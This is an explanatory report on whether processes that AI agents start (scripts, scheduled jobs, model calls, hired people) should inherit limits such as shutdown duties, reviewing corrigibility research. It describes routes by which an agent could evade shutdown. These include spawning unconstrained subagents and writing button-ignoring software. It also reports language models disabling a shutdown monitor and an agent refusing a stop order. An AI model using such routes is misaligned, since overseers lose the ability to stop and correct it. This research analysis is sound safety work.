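# Where tool use ends and subagent creation begins for constrained AI agents

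## Constrained agents and the processes they start

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions such as running commands, sending messages and buying things. A constrained agent does this under a limit on its behaviour, such as a budget or a duty to stop when told. Such agents usually delegate some of the work to programs they write, jobs they schedule, other models they call and people they hire. AI safety researchers have long asked which of these the agent's limit should cover. Some look like tools, whose effects count as the agent's own, while others look like agents in their own right, or "subagents", which need the limit passed on to them, but there is no agreed line between the two.

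Suppose a publisher of city guides asks an agent to update a directory of 400 shops. The publisher gives it a budget of $200, forbids it to change anything outside the directory, and tells it to stop at once if an editor presses a stop button. The agent finds 3,000 photographs with useless file names and writes a short script to rename them. It sets up a job that visits every shop's website at two each morning and notes changes in opening hours. Forty shops give their hours only in Portuguese, so the agent sends those pages to another model for translation. One shop has no website and an address that may be wrong, so the agent pays somebody $15 to walk past and photograph the front.

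On Tuesday afternoon the editor presses the button, and the agent stops. The script finished a day ago and the translations are back, so neither needs stopping. But the photographer is already on the way, and the job runs again at two in the morning and the night after, with no agent watching over it. Whether the agent obeyed depends on whether its duty to stop covered the job and the photographer, which the publisher never settled.

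The riskier-looking steps here have counterparts in real products. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offers "routines" that run hourly, nightly or weekly on the company's machines, even when the user's laptop is closed. RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people, advertises more than 787,000 profiles and suggests storefront inspections as a typical job. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) explains that an agent searches the profiles by skill, location and price, posts a task and pays once the person has done it. The errands so far include checking that a shop address exists, according to the same article. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that an agent helping to run a convention paid a person to deliver beer after finding that supplies were low.

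This report uses *created process* as a neutral term for anything an agent sets going that then acts on its behalf, whether code, a machine, a model or a person.

### What a constraint is

An *impact penalty* discourages an agent from causing change by reducing its reward. The designer picks a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, and subtracts an amount proportional to the distance from that baseline. If *r* is the task reward and *d* the distance, the agent maximises *r* − λ*d*, and the designer raises λ to make it more cautious. Some versions instead measure change in the agent's own power. Attainable utility preservation, for example, penalises actions that alter how well the agent could pursue other goals. The publisher's ban on touching anything outside the directory is a related but cruder constraint, since it forbids those changes outright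 instead of penalising them.

A duty to shut down is part of *corrigibility*, which means accepting correction, modification and shutdown by the people in charge. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid changes sent through designated channels, and treats shutdown as one such change. The restriction to designated channels matters when an agent refuses a shutdown order. Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run real businesses, let about 25 Fortune editors and reporters try its purchasing agent, Vendo. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo refused when one of them told it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human. Whether that was a failure of corrigibility depends on whether the person was entitled to give the order, and journalists trying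 to break the system may well not have been.

A *resource limit* caps how much money, time, energy or computing the agent may use. Andon Labs gave Luna, the agent that runs its shop in San Francisco, a $100,000 budget, a credit card and the goal of making a profit, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store*.

Designers often combine these constraints. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five ranked objectives: deference to people, preserving their access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact (through a form of attainable utility preservation) and, ranked lowest, a bounded reward for the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss of deference. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, has similar requirements. The model should keep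 side effects small, stay within agreed limits on time and cost, and, when a timer runs out, stop work until someone confirms a new scope. It must also keep any sub-agents and third parties it delegates to within the same scope.

### Armstrong's statement of the problem

The argument for extending an agent's limits to the processes it starts goes back at least to Stuart Armstrong's *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015). Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, held that giving an AI an off switch is trivial and that designers can even give the AI a motive to let people press it. But if the AI has already created others to carry on its task, he argued, switching off the original achieves little, because people then have to control or shut down the rest.

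Resource limits fail in the same way. An AI told to achieve a goal within a fixed number of computer cycles could comply by using those cycles to build a second AI with the same goal and no limit, if the allowance is large enough to build it. An instruction to settle for a good-enough result has the same weakness, since an agent can get such a result by creating another agent that never stops improving on it. Confinement has it too, because an "oracle", an AI kept in a box, can stay there while plotting to create a copy outside. In each example, the original agent stays within its stated limit. Armstrong argued that creating more agents with the same goal is a good way to advance almost any goal, and that an agent's motive to shut itself down gives it no reason to shut down others.

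One reader of the post was less worried, suggesting that subagents short of superintelligence would be much less dangerous without their controller, and that banning the creation of superintelligences looked easier than banning all subagents. The reply was that a restricted AI does best by building what the ban forbids, a superintelligence that shares its motives but not its restrictions. Another reader was somewhat reassured that humans, despite their powerful minds, had found it very hard to make subagents. Eleven years later that is less reassuring, because an agent can start another capable agent with a single command.

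The argument is strongest for an agent that searches hard for the best plan and treats its limit as one more condition to satisfy. The directory example doesn't require such strategic behavior. The nightly job kept running after the agent stopped because the stop button shut down only the agent.

A rule that closes the gap has to specify what counts as a subagent, and Armstrong thought subagents were almost impossible to define. His possible examples are hard to classify for different reasons. A corporation might be a subagent, although it consists of people who can each resign. So might a thousand pieces of code that run on different computers and occasionally communicate, though none does much alone. An employee, or a person the AI has seduced, was already an agent before the AI got involved. A virulent idea spreading among people could make them all work for the AI without instructions.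 A pile of rocks with water running through it could be conceptual art or a slow computer, and nobody could tell which by looking. Armstrong tried a definition based on planning and reaction, but immediately saw a way around it.

### Three uses of one word

Part of the confusion comes from the word "subagent". Alignment theorists, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, use it for any agent that another agent creates, whatever it is made of. A created agent that takes over from its creator, for example after a system modifies itself, is a *successor*. Hudson extends corrigibility to created agents by defining *recursive corrigibility*. A goal is recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals, so the property holds throughout the chain of created agents.

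Programmers use "subagent" in a narrower sense. A subagent in Claude Code, as Anthropic describes it, is a specialised assistant with its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), instructions and permissions, which does a side task and returns only a summary. Programmers use subagents mainly to save space in the parent agent's context window. The programmer Simon Willison explains in *Subagents* that context windows are generally limited to around a million tokens, or word fragments, and that models often do better below 200,000. A coding agent that has to search a large body of code therefore starts a fresh copy of itself to do the search, which keeps the clutter out of its own window. The parent agent starts the copy as it would any other tool and waits for the response, so the copy is a subagent and starting it is a tool call.

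The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law on acting for others, defines a subagent as "a person appointed by an agent" to do what the agent has undertaken to do for its principal, the party it acts for. Agency in this legal sense rests on mutual consent between persons or entities (Kleinberger, *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*, 2011). A computer program cannot consent, so lawyers would not count the directory agent as an agent or the translation model as a subagent.

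From here on, this report uses "subagent" in the alignment theorists' sense, but makes it depend on how people decide to treat a process. A *subagent* is a created process that people treat as an agent, so its creator must pass its own constraints on to it. A *tool* is a created process whose behaviour people treat as the creating agent's own act, so it needs no separate rule. *Propagation* is the passing of a constraint from an agent to the agents it creates, and from those to the agents they create. A *broad* definition of "subagent" covers many created processes, and a *narrow* one covers few. Whether a process counts as a subagent or a tool does not depend on what programmers or lawyers call it.

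### Eight test cases

All but one of the cases below slightly extend the directory agent's week, and any proposed dividing line has to classify each case sensibly.

1. **A one-off script that renames files.** It runs for a second and does what its lines dictate. Still, the agent set it going and it acts on the agent's behalf, so a loosely worded definition sweeps it in.

2. **A nightly job that outlives the agent's session.** The code can be as dull as the renaming script, and the difficulty lies entirely in its going on after the agent has stopped. A small design choice can remove it: Claude Code also has scheduled tasks that belong to a session, up to 50 at once, and Anthropic gives the agent a tool for deleting them.

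3. **A program that adjusts itself by feedback.** Say it raises and lowers an advertising bid to hold the directory at a thousand visitors a day. It has a target and makes up for disturbances, which sounds like an agent, but the logic is a thermostat's. It also spends money.

4. **One call to another model for a translation.** The model that does the translating may be far more capable than the agent that calls it. Yet it receives a text, returns a text and has no means of doing anything else.

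5. **A second model instance with tools and an hour's task.** Programmers already call this a subagent. The mechanism is much the same as for the translation, with more time and more access, and it is hard to say how much more of either makes the difference.

6. **A newly trained model.** An agent that trains a small model to sort photographs chooses the data and the objective, but it does not write the resulting behaviour line by line and may be unable to predict it. The finished model stays on disk for others to copy. If it is capable enough to take over the directory, it is a successor as well.

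7. **A person paid to photograph a shopfront.** A person is an agent on almost any account, with plans and a conscience. On this errand, though, the person does roughly what a camera on a drone would do.

8. **A person hired to run a project at their own discretion.** Luna comes close to this. It found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them afterwards, and it hired a contractor and two employees, as NDTV reports. It would be odd to call a project manager a tool, but nobody can install an impact penalty in one, and a duty to shut down cannot simply pass to an employee. Andon Labs has in fact loosened the tie on purpose: Lichtenberg notes that the company itself formally employs the two workers and guarantees their pay, so that their livelihoods do not rest on an AI's judgment alone.

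### Two ways to get the line wrong

A definition of "subagent" can leave out a real one. If the publisher's rule had covered only "other AI models", the second model instance would have inherited the duty to stop, but the nightly job and the project manager would have carried on. With a careless agent, such gaps cause occasional accidents. The kind of agent Armstrong had in mind is a bigger problem, because its search for good plans will tend to find the ones that use whatever the definition leaves out.

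A definition of a subagent can also be so broad that it includes tools. OpenAI lists "spawning sub-agents" alongside hacking and self-modification as high-risk activities that its models may never undertake without explicit authorisation. This rule is workable if the phrase means a second instance with tools and an hour to work. If it also covered single model calls and scripts, the directory agent would need authorisation for its translations and would have to impose a stop-work duty on a script that finishes before anyone could invoke the duty. The lost time would probably be a smaller problem than careless approval. OpenAI warns that users who must repeatedly confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything, and a user with that habit will also approve a dangerous request.

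How much harm either error does depends on the constraint. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code subagent's requests count toward the same usage limits as the conversation that started it, so a usage cap holds whatever the subagent is called. A stop order is harder to enforce, because someone has to deliver it to each process separately, and any process missing from the list will keep running. The effect of an impact penalty depends largely on how long impact is measured. If the measurement includes everything that follows from the agent's actions, the nightly job's effects count against the agent even under a narrow definition, but if it ends with the agent's session, they count against nobody.

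## Why a rule about created agents needs a definition

AI safety researchers have tried several times to write the duty to pass on a shutdown command into an agent's goal, precisely enough to prove theorems about it. Each attempt has to distinguish actions that create an agent nobody can stop from actions that don't, but so far the proofs have taken that distinction as given. This matters more in some proposals than in others, and in the oldest one the agent would ignore even a perfect definition of those actions.

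### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied an agent with a button that is supposed to make it stop. Stuart Armstrong was one of the four authors. Their agent maximises a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible course of events. The programmers have two ingredients for this function: a *task utility*, their first and possibly mistaken attempt to describe what they want done, and a *shutdown utility*, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the result meets five requirements:

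1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to get others to press it.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises the task utility.

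The fourth requirement is harder to check than the others. Those can be checked by watching one agent and one button, but for this one somebody has to go through everything the agent has made and decide what counts as an agent. Soares and colleagues mention subagents, successors, subsystems, new processes and new hardware without defining any of them. That is reasonable in a toy model, where the programmers can assume that the shutdown utility function covers the right things.

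Later work on shutdown often leaves this requirement out. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) treats it as out of scope, and attributes to the philosopher Elliott Thornley a version of the problem with only two conditions, neither of which mentions created agents. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) keeps the requirement. It says an agent obeys a shutdown order only if the order leads to shutdown, which it defines to include the shutdown of the agent's subagents. One of the two authors acknowledged in a comment on the forum post *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* that obedience in this sense "needs a definition of 'shutting down subagents'".

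### An agent that pays nothing to stay stoppable

If the two ingredients are combined in the obvious way, with the task utility applying if nobody presses the button and the shutdown utility if somebody does, the agent has a reason to influence whether the button is pressed unless it expects the same utility either way. Suppose it expects 100 from carrying on with its task. If shutting down gives it only 50, it has a reason to keep people away from the button, and if shutting down gives it 200, it has a reason to provoke them into pressing it. Setting the shutdown utility to exactly 100 works only until the agent's prospects change, for example because it wins a lottery.

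Soares and colleagues therefore tried a variation on a technique of Armstrong's, in which the payment follows the agent's prospects. The agent first takes some action *a*, and then people either press the button or don't. If they press it, the agent receives the shutdown utility plus a correction term *f*:

*f*(*a*) = (expected task utility after *a* if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown utility after *a* if somebody presses)

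The second part cancels what the agent expected from the shutdown utility, and the first part replaces it with what the agent would have expected from carrying on. The agent therefore expects the same total whether or not anybody presses, so it won't give up anything to make pressing more or less likely. It still shuts down when somebody presses, because *f* is fixed by then and only the shutdown utility depends on what the agent does next.

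The problem comes from what the agent builds before anyone presses the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and will write the software controlling all the heavy machinery. The software can either bring the machines to a safe halt when somebody presses the button or ignore the button. Suppose that leaving out the stop function saves a little time, worth 0.01 to the project, and that the shutdown utility is 1,000 lower if the machines keep running after somebody presses the button.

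| | Software that obeys the button | Software that ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Expected task utility if nobody presses | 100 | 100.01 |
| Expected shutdown utility if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction term *f* | 100 − 0 = 100 | 100.01 + 1,000 = 1,100.01 |
| Agent's total if nobody presses | 100 | 100.01 |
| Agent's total if somebody presses | 0 + 100 = 100 | −1,000 + 1,100.01 = 100.01 |

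The agent writes the software that ignores the button, and it would do so even if the penalty were a million. By Theorem 6 of the paper, the agent always prefers whichever of two actions has the higher expected task utility, however small the gain and however large the loss in shutdown utility. This happens because the correction term rises by 1,000 to offset the penalty of 1,000, so the agent is still 0.01 ahead even if people press the button and the machines keep running.

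A better definition of a subagent would not help this agent, because the shutdown utility in the example already distinguishes the two kinds of software without error, and the correction term then cancels the penalty. Soares and colleagues trace the failure to a conflict with the fifth requirement. An agent that must act exactly like a task-utility maximiser until somebody presses the button will take the extra 0.01, because any such maximiser would. They add that Armstrong's own version of the technique avoids this failure but still makes agents act as if they held false beliefs and accept bad gambles.

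The design also fails when the agent builds something that hardly anyone would call an agent. Suppose the task gives a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the agent expects 5 if it just watches the toss. It can instead build a small mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, and since the correction term gives the agent the reward it would expect in the unpressed case, building the arm raises its expected reward to 10. A narrow definition of a subagent would not cover the arm, and a broad one would not help, because it would require the arm to stop only after the button has been pressed, when the arm has already done its job.

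### Is the machinery's software a tool or a subagent?

Theorem 6 holds either way because it compares only expected utilities. The question comes up when someone has to write a shutdown utility that returns −1,000 for one program and 0 for the other.

If the software is a tool, its behaviour is the agent's own, so the agent has not shut down while its diggers are still digging. The first requirement then covers the machines, but the programmers have to define shutting down, which Soares and colleagues also thought was hard. An agent that drops control of its machinery as soon as it gets the signal may endanger people nearby. If it should instead dismantle whatever it has started to build, parts of it have to stay active for hours or days.

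If the software is a subagent, the fourth requirement applies, and the software must itself obey shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues seem to read the example this way, since they use it to illustrate the failure to preserve shutdown behaviour in new subsystems. This reading is broad, because the software could be as simple as the nightly job in the directory example, with a fixed routine for each machine and no planning. But people install stop buttons to prevent things like a crane swinging on after its operator has gone, so a definition that excluded the software for being too simple would be a poor one for this purpose.

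The choice also affects how the agent may comply. If the machines are its tools, the agent can be their only connection and halt them just before it shuts down. This method fails if the agent crashes or someone cuts its power before it can halt them. If the machines are subagents, each one has to respond to the button directly, and so does any further program the control software starts.

Either way, making the machines stoppable means giving something up, and Soares and colleagues did not know how much an agent should be willing to give up. They point out that the agent should not put stoppability above everything else, because it could then use up valuable resources checking and rechecking that it can still shut down. A broad definition makes this worse, since it gives the agent more to check.

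### Hudson's penalty

Hudson published the corrigibility transformation in October 2025 and revised it in August 2026. The basic version deals with a single agent. It lets the agent refuse any shutdown request or other update without penalty, then rewards it for each action as though it had refused, with a small bonus if it accepts.

Hudson illustrates this with an agent that can either cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request or take a detour to a button that disables such requests. Suppose the direct route is worth 100 to an agent that refuses requests, and the detour is worth 95. With a bonus of 1, taking the direct route and accepting any request is worth 101, more than every alternative. In a test with a similar layout, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs, about as often as the environment sent a request. Agents trained with each of the four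 other methods accepted shutdown in less than 10% of runs.

An agent like this might still create others that refuse to shut down. Hudson suggests two possible motives in *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, a forum post written shortly before the paper. An incorrigible agent may take fewer resources to make, and it is more likely to finish the job, since nobody can redirect it. To remove the second motive, Hudson lets each agent veto updates to all its descendants. The creator's reward is calculated as though it had used the veto, with a bonus for not using it, so the creator loses no reward by making descendants that accept updates.

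That leaves the difference in cost, which Hudson handles with a penalty. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, counting everything the agent expects to follow from it. Let *A*ₙᵣ꜀ be the set of actions that create agents which are not recursively corrigible. The penalised value is then

*Q*(*s*, *a*) − δₚ if *a* is in *A*ₙᵣ꜀, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) otherwise,

where the penalty δₚ is larger than the whole range of *Q*. If action values run from −20 to 100, the range is 120, and a penalty of 121 will do. Even the most valuable action in the set then drops to −21, below the least valuable action outside it. An agent with this goal would not skip the stop function on its diggers to gain 0.01, provided the set includes writing such software. The charge of 1,000 in the 2015 design had no effect because the correction term refunded it. Hudson's penalty comes off the value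 of the action itself, whether or not anybody ever presses a button, and nothing refunds it.

Theorem 3.6 states that the resulting goal is recursively corrigible and that the penalised goal loses no performance as long as nobody requests an update. The proof deals with created agents in a few lines. No action in the set can be the best one available, so the agent never has a reason to take one. It follows that the agent never has a reason to create an agent that is not recursively corrigible, but this follows only if the set contains every action that creates such an agent.

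Hudson assumes the set is known. To specify it, someone would have to decide for each action whether it creates an agent, what goal that agent would have, and which further agents that goal would give it a reason to create. Hudson leaves a comprehensive definition of agent-creating actions to others, and suggests that for now designers could approximate the set as actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. In the forum post, Hudson doubts that anyone will find such a definition but is more hopeful that an AI could learn the category from examples in training. The experiments don't test this because they all use the basic transformation.

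The stopgap covers at most one of the eight test cases, the newly trained model. One of Hudson's own experiments suggests that this coverage is too narrow. Hudson gave three language models coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would have them shut down if it noticed the cheating. When the prompt set passing the tests as the goal and mentioned that the models could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed version of the same goal, they did so 1% of the time. Since the prompt's wording strongly affected whether these models tried to avoid shutdown, an agent could create an incorrigible agent by starting a second model instance with a badly chosen prompt, without training anything.

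### What happens if the set is wrong

Suppose an agent needs help and has three options. Training an incorrigible model is worth 100 to it, starting an existing model with an incorrigible prompt is worth 99, and setting up a corrigible helper, which takes longer, is worth 90. With no penalty, the agent trains the model. Under Hudson's stopgap with a penalty of 121, the value of training drops to −21, so the agent starts the existing model with the incorrigible prompt instead and still gets an incorrigible helper.

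The guarantee then lapses completely. Theorem 3.6 doesn't limit how many incorrigible agents an omitted action can create, or how capable they are. Soares and colleagues opposed penalties for building agents without shutdown buttons, partly because a capable agent might find ways around the penalties. An incomplete definition also weakens the veto scheme. Hudson wants people to be able to update every descendant directly, but they won't have built a channel for stopping the nightly job if they haven't classed it as a descendant.

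A set that is too large causes a different problem. Because the penalty exceeds the whole range of values, putting an action in the set effectively bans it. Suppose a cautious designer includes all code that runs without supervision. For the directory agent, renaming 3,000 photographs with a script might be worth 100, renaming them one at a time 60, and doing nothing 0. The penalty lowers the script's value to −21, so the agent renames the photographs one at a time. It has no substitute for the nightly job, so the directory's opening hours go out of date. A coding agent under the same rule would avoid writing any program meant to run on its own.

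In principle, the agent could avoid the ban by making each program corrigible, since Hudson's set covers only incorrigible creations. A stop command would probably be enough for the nightly job, but corrigibility makes little sense for a script that finishes within a second. If people also count as created agents, the directory agent can't hire anybody, because nobody can guarantee that a photographer, or anyone the photographer asks for help, will accept every change of plan.

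Hudson argues in *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* that it is safer to make the category too wide than too narrow, because occasionally penalising a useful action reduces performance slightly but leaves recursive corrigibility intact. That seems right if mistakes are rare and the agent has a nearly equivalent alternative. The loss from a mistake is the gap between the banned action and the best permitted one, which is 40 in the photograph example and could be most of the agent's usefulness in programming. Theorem 3.6 does not capture this loss because it measures performance by the goal with the penalty already included, so a coding agent that does nothing because it may not write code still counts as performing as well as it can.

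Widening the set of penalized actions also stops making the agent safer at some point. If the set contained every action, the penalty would lower every action's value equally and leave their order unchanged, so the agent would behave as if there were no penalty. The scheme needs at least one permitted action, even if that is only doing nothing.

The veto becomes harder to run as more things count as descendants. In the simple case, an agent would do best by refusing all updates, and Hudson's method uses the value of refusing them all. If refusing only some would be better, the method has to compare every combination of refusals and acceptances, and with 20 descendants there are more than a million. Hudson notes that this is not a problem if the descendants share a reward function and all update in the same way. It could be a problem for an agent that has set up 20 different kinds of process.

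Hudson has also suggested that incorrigible descendants may be better treated as part of a broader problem, keeping agents to reversible actions. A general method for doing that could prevent incorrigible descendants along with other disasters, such as a corrigible agent starting a nuclear war. It would not need a definition of an agent, but it would need a measure of reversibility, which is difficult because whether an action can be undone may depend on what people know. For example, someone can undo the nightly job by deleting one line from a schedule only if they know the line is there.

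### Nayebi's agents that spawn others

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* takes another approach and makes inheritance part of creating an agent. Nayebi's agent has a spawn action that starts a new process from source code, a model's weights or a prompt. The model of the world then includes a list of all active subagents. To count as corrigible, an agent must shut down on request and leave the off switch alone. The same requirements apply to every subagent it spawns, and to any subagents those spawn in turn.

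This covers far more than Hudson's stopgap does.

| Test case | Hudson's stopgap: training a network on an incorrigible goal | Nayebi's spawn: starting a process from code, weights or a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One-off renaming script | Not covered | Covered |
| 2. Nightly job | Not covered | Depends on how the agent sets it up |
| 3. Program that adjusts itself by feedback | Not covered | Covered |
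| 4. One translation call | Not covered | Arguably covered |
| 5. Second model instance with tools | Not covered | Covered |
| 6. Newly trained model | Covered if its goal is incorrigible | Covered once somebody runs it |
| 7. Person paid for a photograph | Not covered | Not covered |
| 8. Person hired to run a project | Not covered | Not covered |

It is unclear whether the nightly job counts as a subagent because Nayebi leaves the list of possible actions to the designer and gives "write" and "spawn" as separate examples. On many computers, an agent can schedule a job by writing one line to a file, and the operating system then starts the job every night. If the designer classes this as writing, the job inherits nothing. The designer therefore decides what counts as a subagent when sorting commands into types, perhaps without noticing.

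The breadth of the spawn action causes another difficulty, because each spawned process is supposed to inherit the creator's five values, including truthfulness and deference to people. A second model instance can perhaps be given something like these values, but a renaming script can't. The difficulty doesn't arise in the mathematics, because Nayebi defines spawning so that the values carry over.

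Nayebi's Theorem 3, the main result for agents that act over many rounds, limits the probability that an agent fails when its values are slightly wrong or its planning is slightly off. Failure means that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off unasked, lies or does something irreversible. It does not include misbehaviour by a subagent. For each round, the proof calculates how much the agent would have gained by replacing a bad move with a good one, and it does not treat spawning separately. The theorem therefore supports the claim that an agent with these values will probably behave well, and the same reasoning would apply to a descendant that has them. However, it gives no reason to think that a real descendant would have them, which is the difficult part of the fourth requirement.

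The limit also loosens quickly over time because it contains a factor that grows with the number of rounds. If each round counts half as much as the one before, this factor is 1,023 after ten rounds and more than a million after twenty, so the limit is useful only if the errors in the agent's values and planning are tiny. Descendants add to the risk. If an agent has spawned 100 others and each has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 10%.

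In the workshop version of the paper, published in February 2026, Nayebi cautions that the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models. In that version, Nayebi also considers attackers who make a corrigible descendant incorrigible by overwriting its inherited values.

Nayebi argues for building inheritance in instead of inspecting each new agent. No program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. For any computer program, someone could build an agent that breaks the rules exactly when that program finishes. A program that could inspect every agent perfectly could therefore determine which programs finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. Nayebi says inspection over a fixed number of steps is feasible, but the test used in the proof passes any agent whose estimated rate of violations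 is below a quarter, so an agent that breaks the rules in one run out of ten can pass.

The impossibility result is about arbitrary agents, but much of what agents create is simpler. Anyone who reads the renaming script can see that it goes through a list of 3,000 files and ends. Nobody can check a second model instance that way when it has tools and an hour to work, so Nayebi's argument for building the constraint in is much stronger for such processes.

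## Goal-directed behaviour as the dividing line

A natural test is whether a created process pursues a goal. One that does would be a subagent, and one that only carries out instructions would be a tool. This fits the reason people worry about subagents. Armstrong's second AI, built within a computing budget but not bound by one, is dangerous because it has the same goal as the first and can search for ways to reach it, which the renaming script can't do.

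Nobody can observe a process's goal directly, so the definitions researchers have proposed rely on things an observer can check. These definitions conflict on some of the most ordinary things that AI agents create.

### Predicting behaviour from goals

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. In the *physical stance*, an observer works from the thing's materials and the laws of physics. In the *design stance*, the observer ignores the physics and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, for example, without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. In the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts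 that it will act to get what it wants.

Anyone who has read the schedule for the nightly job in the directory example can predict that it will run at two in the morning and record the opening hours. Saying that the job wants to know when the shops open doesn't improve that prediction. There is no such specification for the project manager. But if the manager wants the directory finished by June and believes the printer is slow, an observer can predict that the manager will send the files to the printer early.

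The intentional stance works on a surprising range of things. Dennett applies it to chess computers, clams and thermostats, and mentions an electrician who protected a water pump by thinking of lightning as looking for the best way to the ground. This raises the worry that it works on everything. We could predict a lectern's behaviour perfectly by supposing that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett replies that this prediction gives us nothing new, since we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the belief and the desire to fit.

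On this view, something is an agent if treating it as one reliably gives predictions that would otherwise be hard to get. Dennett denies that this makes agency depend on who is looking, even though a good engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning beliefs and a sufficiently good physicist could do the same for a person. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, he argues, but how well it predicts is an objective fact. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street would still miss a real pattern, namely that a stockbroker could have placed the same order with countless different movements and had the same effect on the market.

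This excludes the lectern and the renaming script, but it doesn't set a threshold for how much predictive help is needed. Dennett thought that sorting real believers from things that are merely useful to treat as believers would be endless unless somebody ended it by fiat. A rule about subagents needs a cutoff set by fiat, because a process either inherits the stop order or doesn't.

### Armstrong's reactive planners

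*The subagent problem is really hard* defines subagents as "reactive intelligences with planning abilities", the best definition Armstrong could find. An observer could look for them by checking whether random events that should have large effects have smaller ones than expected. For example, a meteor heading for Earth should have an enormous effect on the future. If it has very little, something probably saw it coming and diverted it.

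This definition captures a feature that matters for safety, since a process that corrects for surprises is harder to stop than one that doesn't. But Armstrong immediately saw that an AI could program its subagents not to be reactive in whatever sense the definition used. If the test involved small disturbances, for example, a subagent could ignore those and respond only to large ones.

Armstrong's other objection involves an alien on an asteroid that will take control of the solar system if, and only if, it detects no subagent on Earth. The future is then more tightly controlled without a subagent on Earth than with one, so the test gives the opposite of the right answer. The directory has a more ordinary version of the problem. If an editor quietly repairs the listings whenever the nightly job garbles them, the listings recover from every disturbance. An observer who sees only the listings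 may conclude that the job is a resilient planner, when it is the editor who is reacting and planning.

### Devices and agents

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's comparison into a calculation but leaves out the design stance. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs, then tries two kinds of description. A *device* description is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, such as "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating". An *agent* description is a goal plus the assumption that the system usually chooses the action that best serves it.

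For each kind, the observer calculates how probable the recorded behaviour would be, averaged over all the descriptions of that kind. If *D* is this probability for devices and *G* is the probability for agents, and the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

probability that the system is an agent = *G* / (*G* + *D*).

A good description is simple and fits the behaviour. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor description of a falling stone because it doesn't explain the stone's curved path, while Newton's laws do. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, includes a network that picks moves without looking ahead. The network's rule is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well, so the network looks like an agent even though it only reacts. Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on the "knife edge" between device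 and agent because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

A simplified version of their set-up illustrates the calculation. A robot that can move in four directions starts facing east, walks five squares along a corridor until it reaches a wall, then turns north and walks five squares to a charging point. Three other charging points all lie in the opposite direction. The observer considers devices that react only to the direction they last moved in and whether the way ahead is clear.

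The observer doesn't know the device's rules in advance. In each new situation, the observer gives every direction a probability of 1/4, then raises a direction's probability to 2/5, 3/6 and so on as the robot keeps choosing it.

| Situation | What the robot does | Probability if it is a device |
|---|---|---|
| Heading east, way clear | Goes east five times | 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 = 1/56 |
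| Heading east, way blocked | Goes north once | 1/4 |
| Heading north, way clear | Goes north four times | 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 = 1/35 |
| All ten moves | | 1/56 × 1/4 × 1/35 = 1/7,840 |

If the robot is an agent, there is a 1/4 chance that its goal is the charging point it reached. The observer doesn't know how reliably the robot picks the best move, so the probability of a best move starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3, 3/4 and eventually 10/11. These ten fractions multiply to 1/11, so the probability of the whole walk is 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44. The other three goals add almost nothing to this. The odds are therefore 7,840 to 44, or about 178 to 1, and the probability that the robot is an agent is 99.4%.

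Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probability of the behaviour under each description, so lower is better. A difference of 2.3 means one description makes the behaviour ten times as probable as the other.

| What the triangle does | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
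|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with a probability of 92% |

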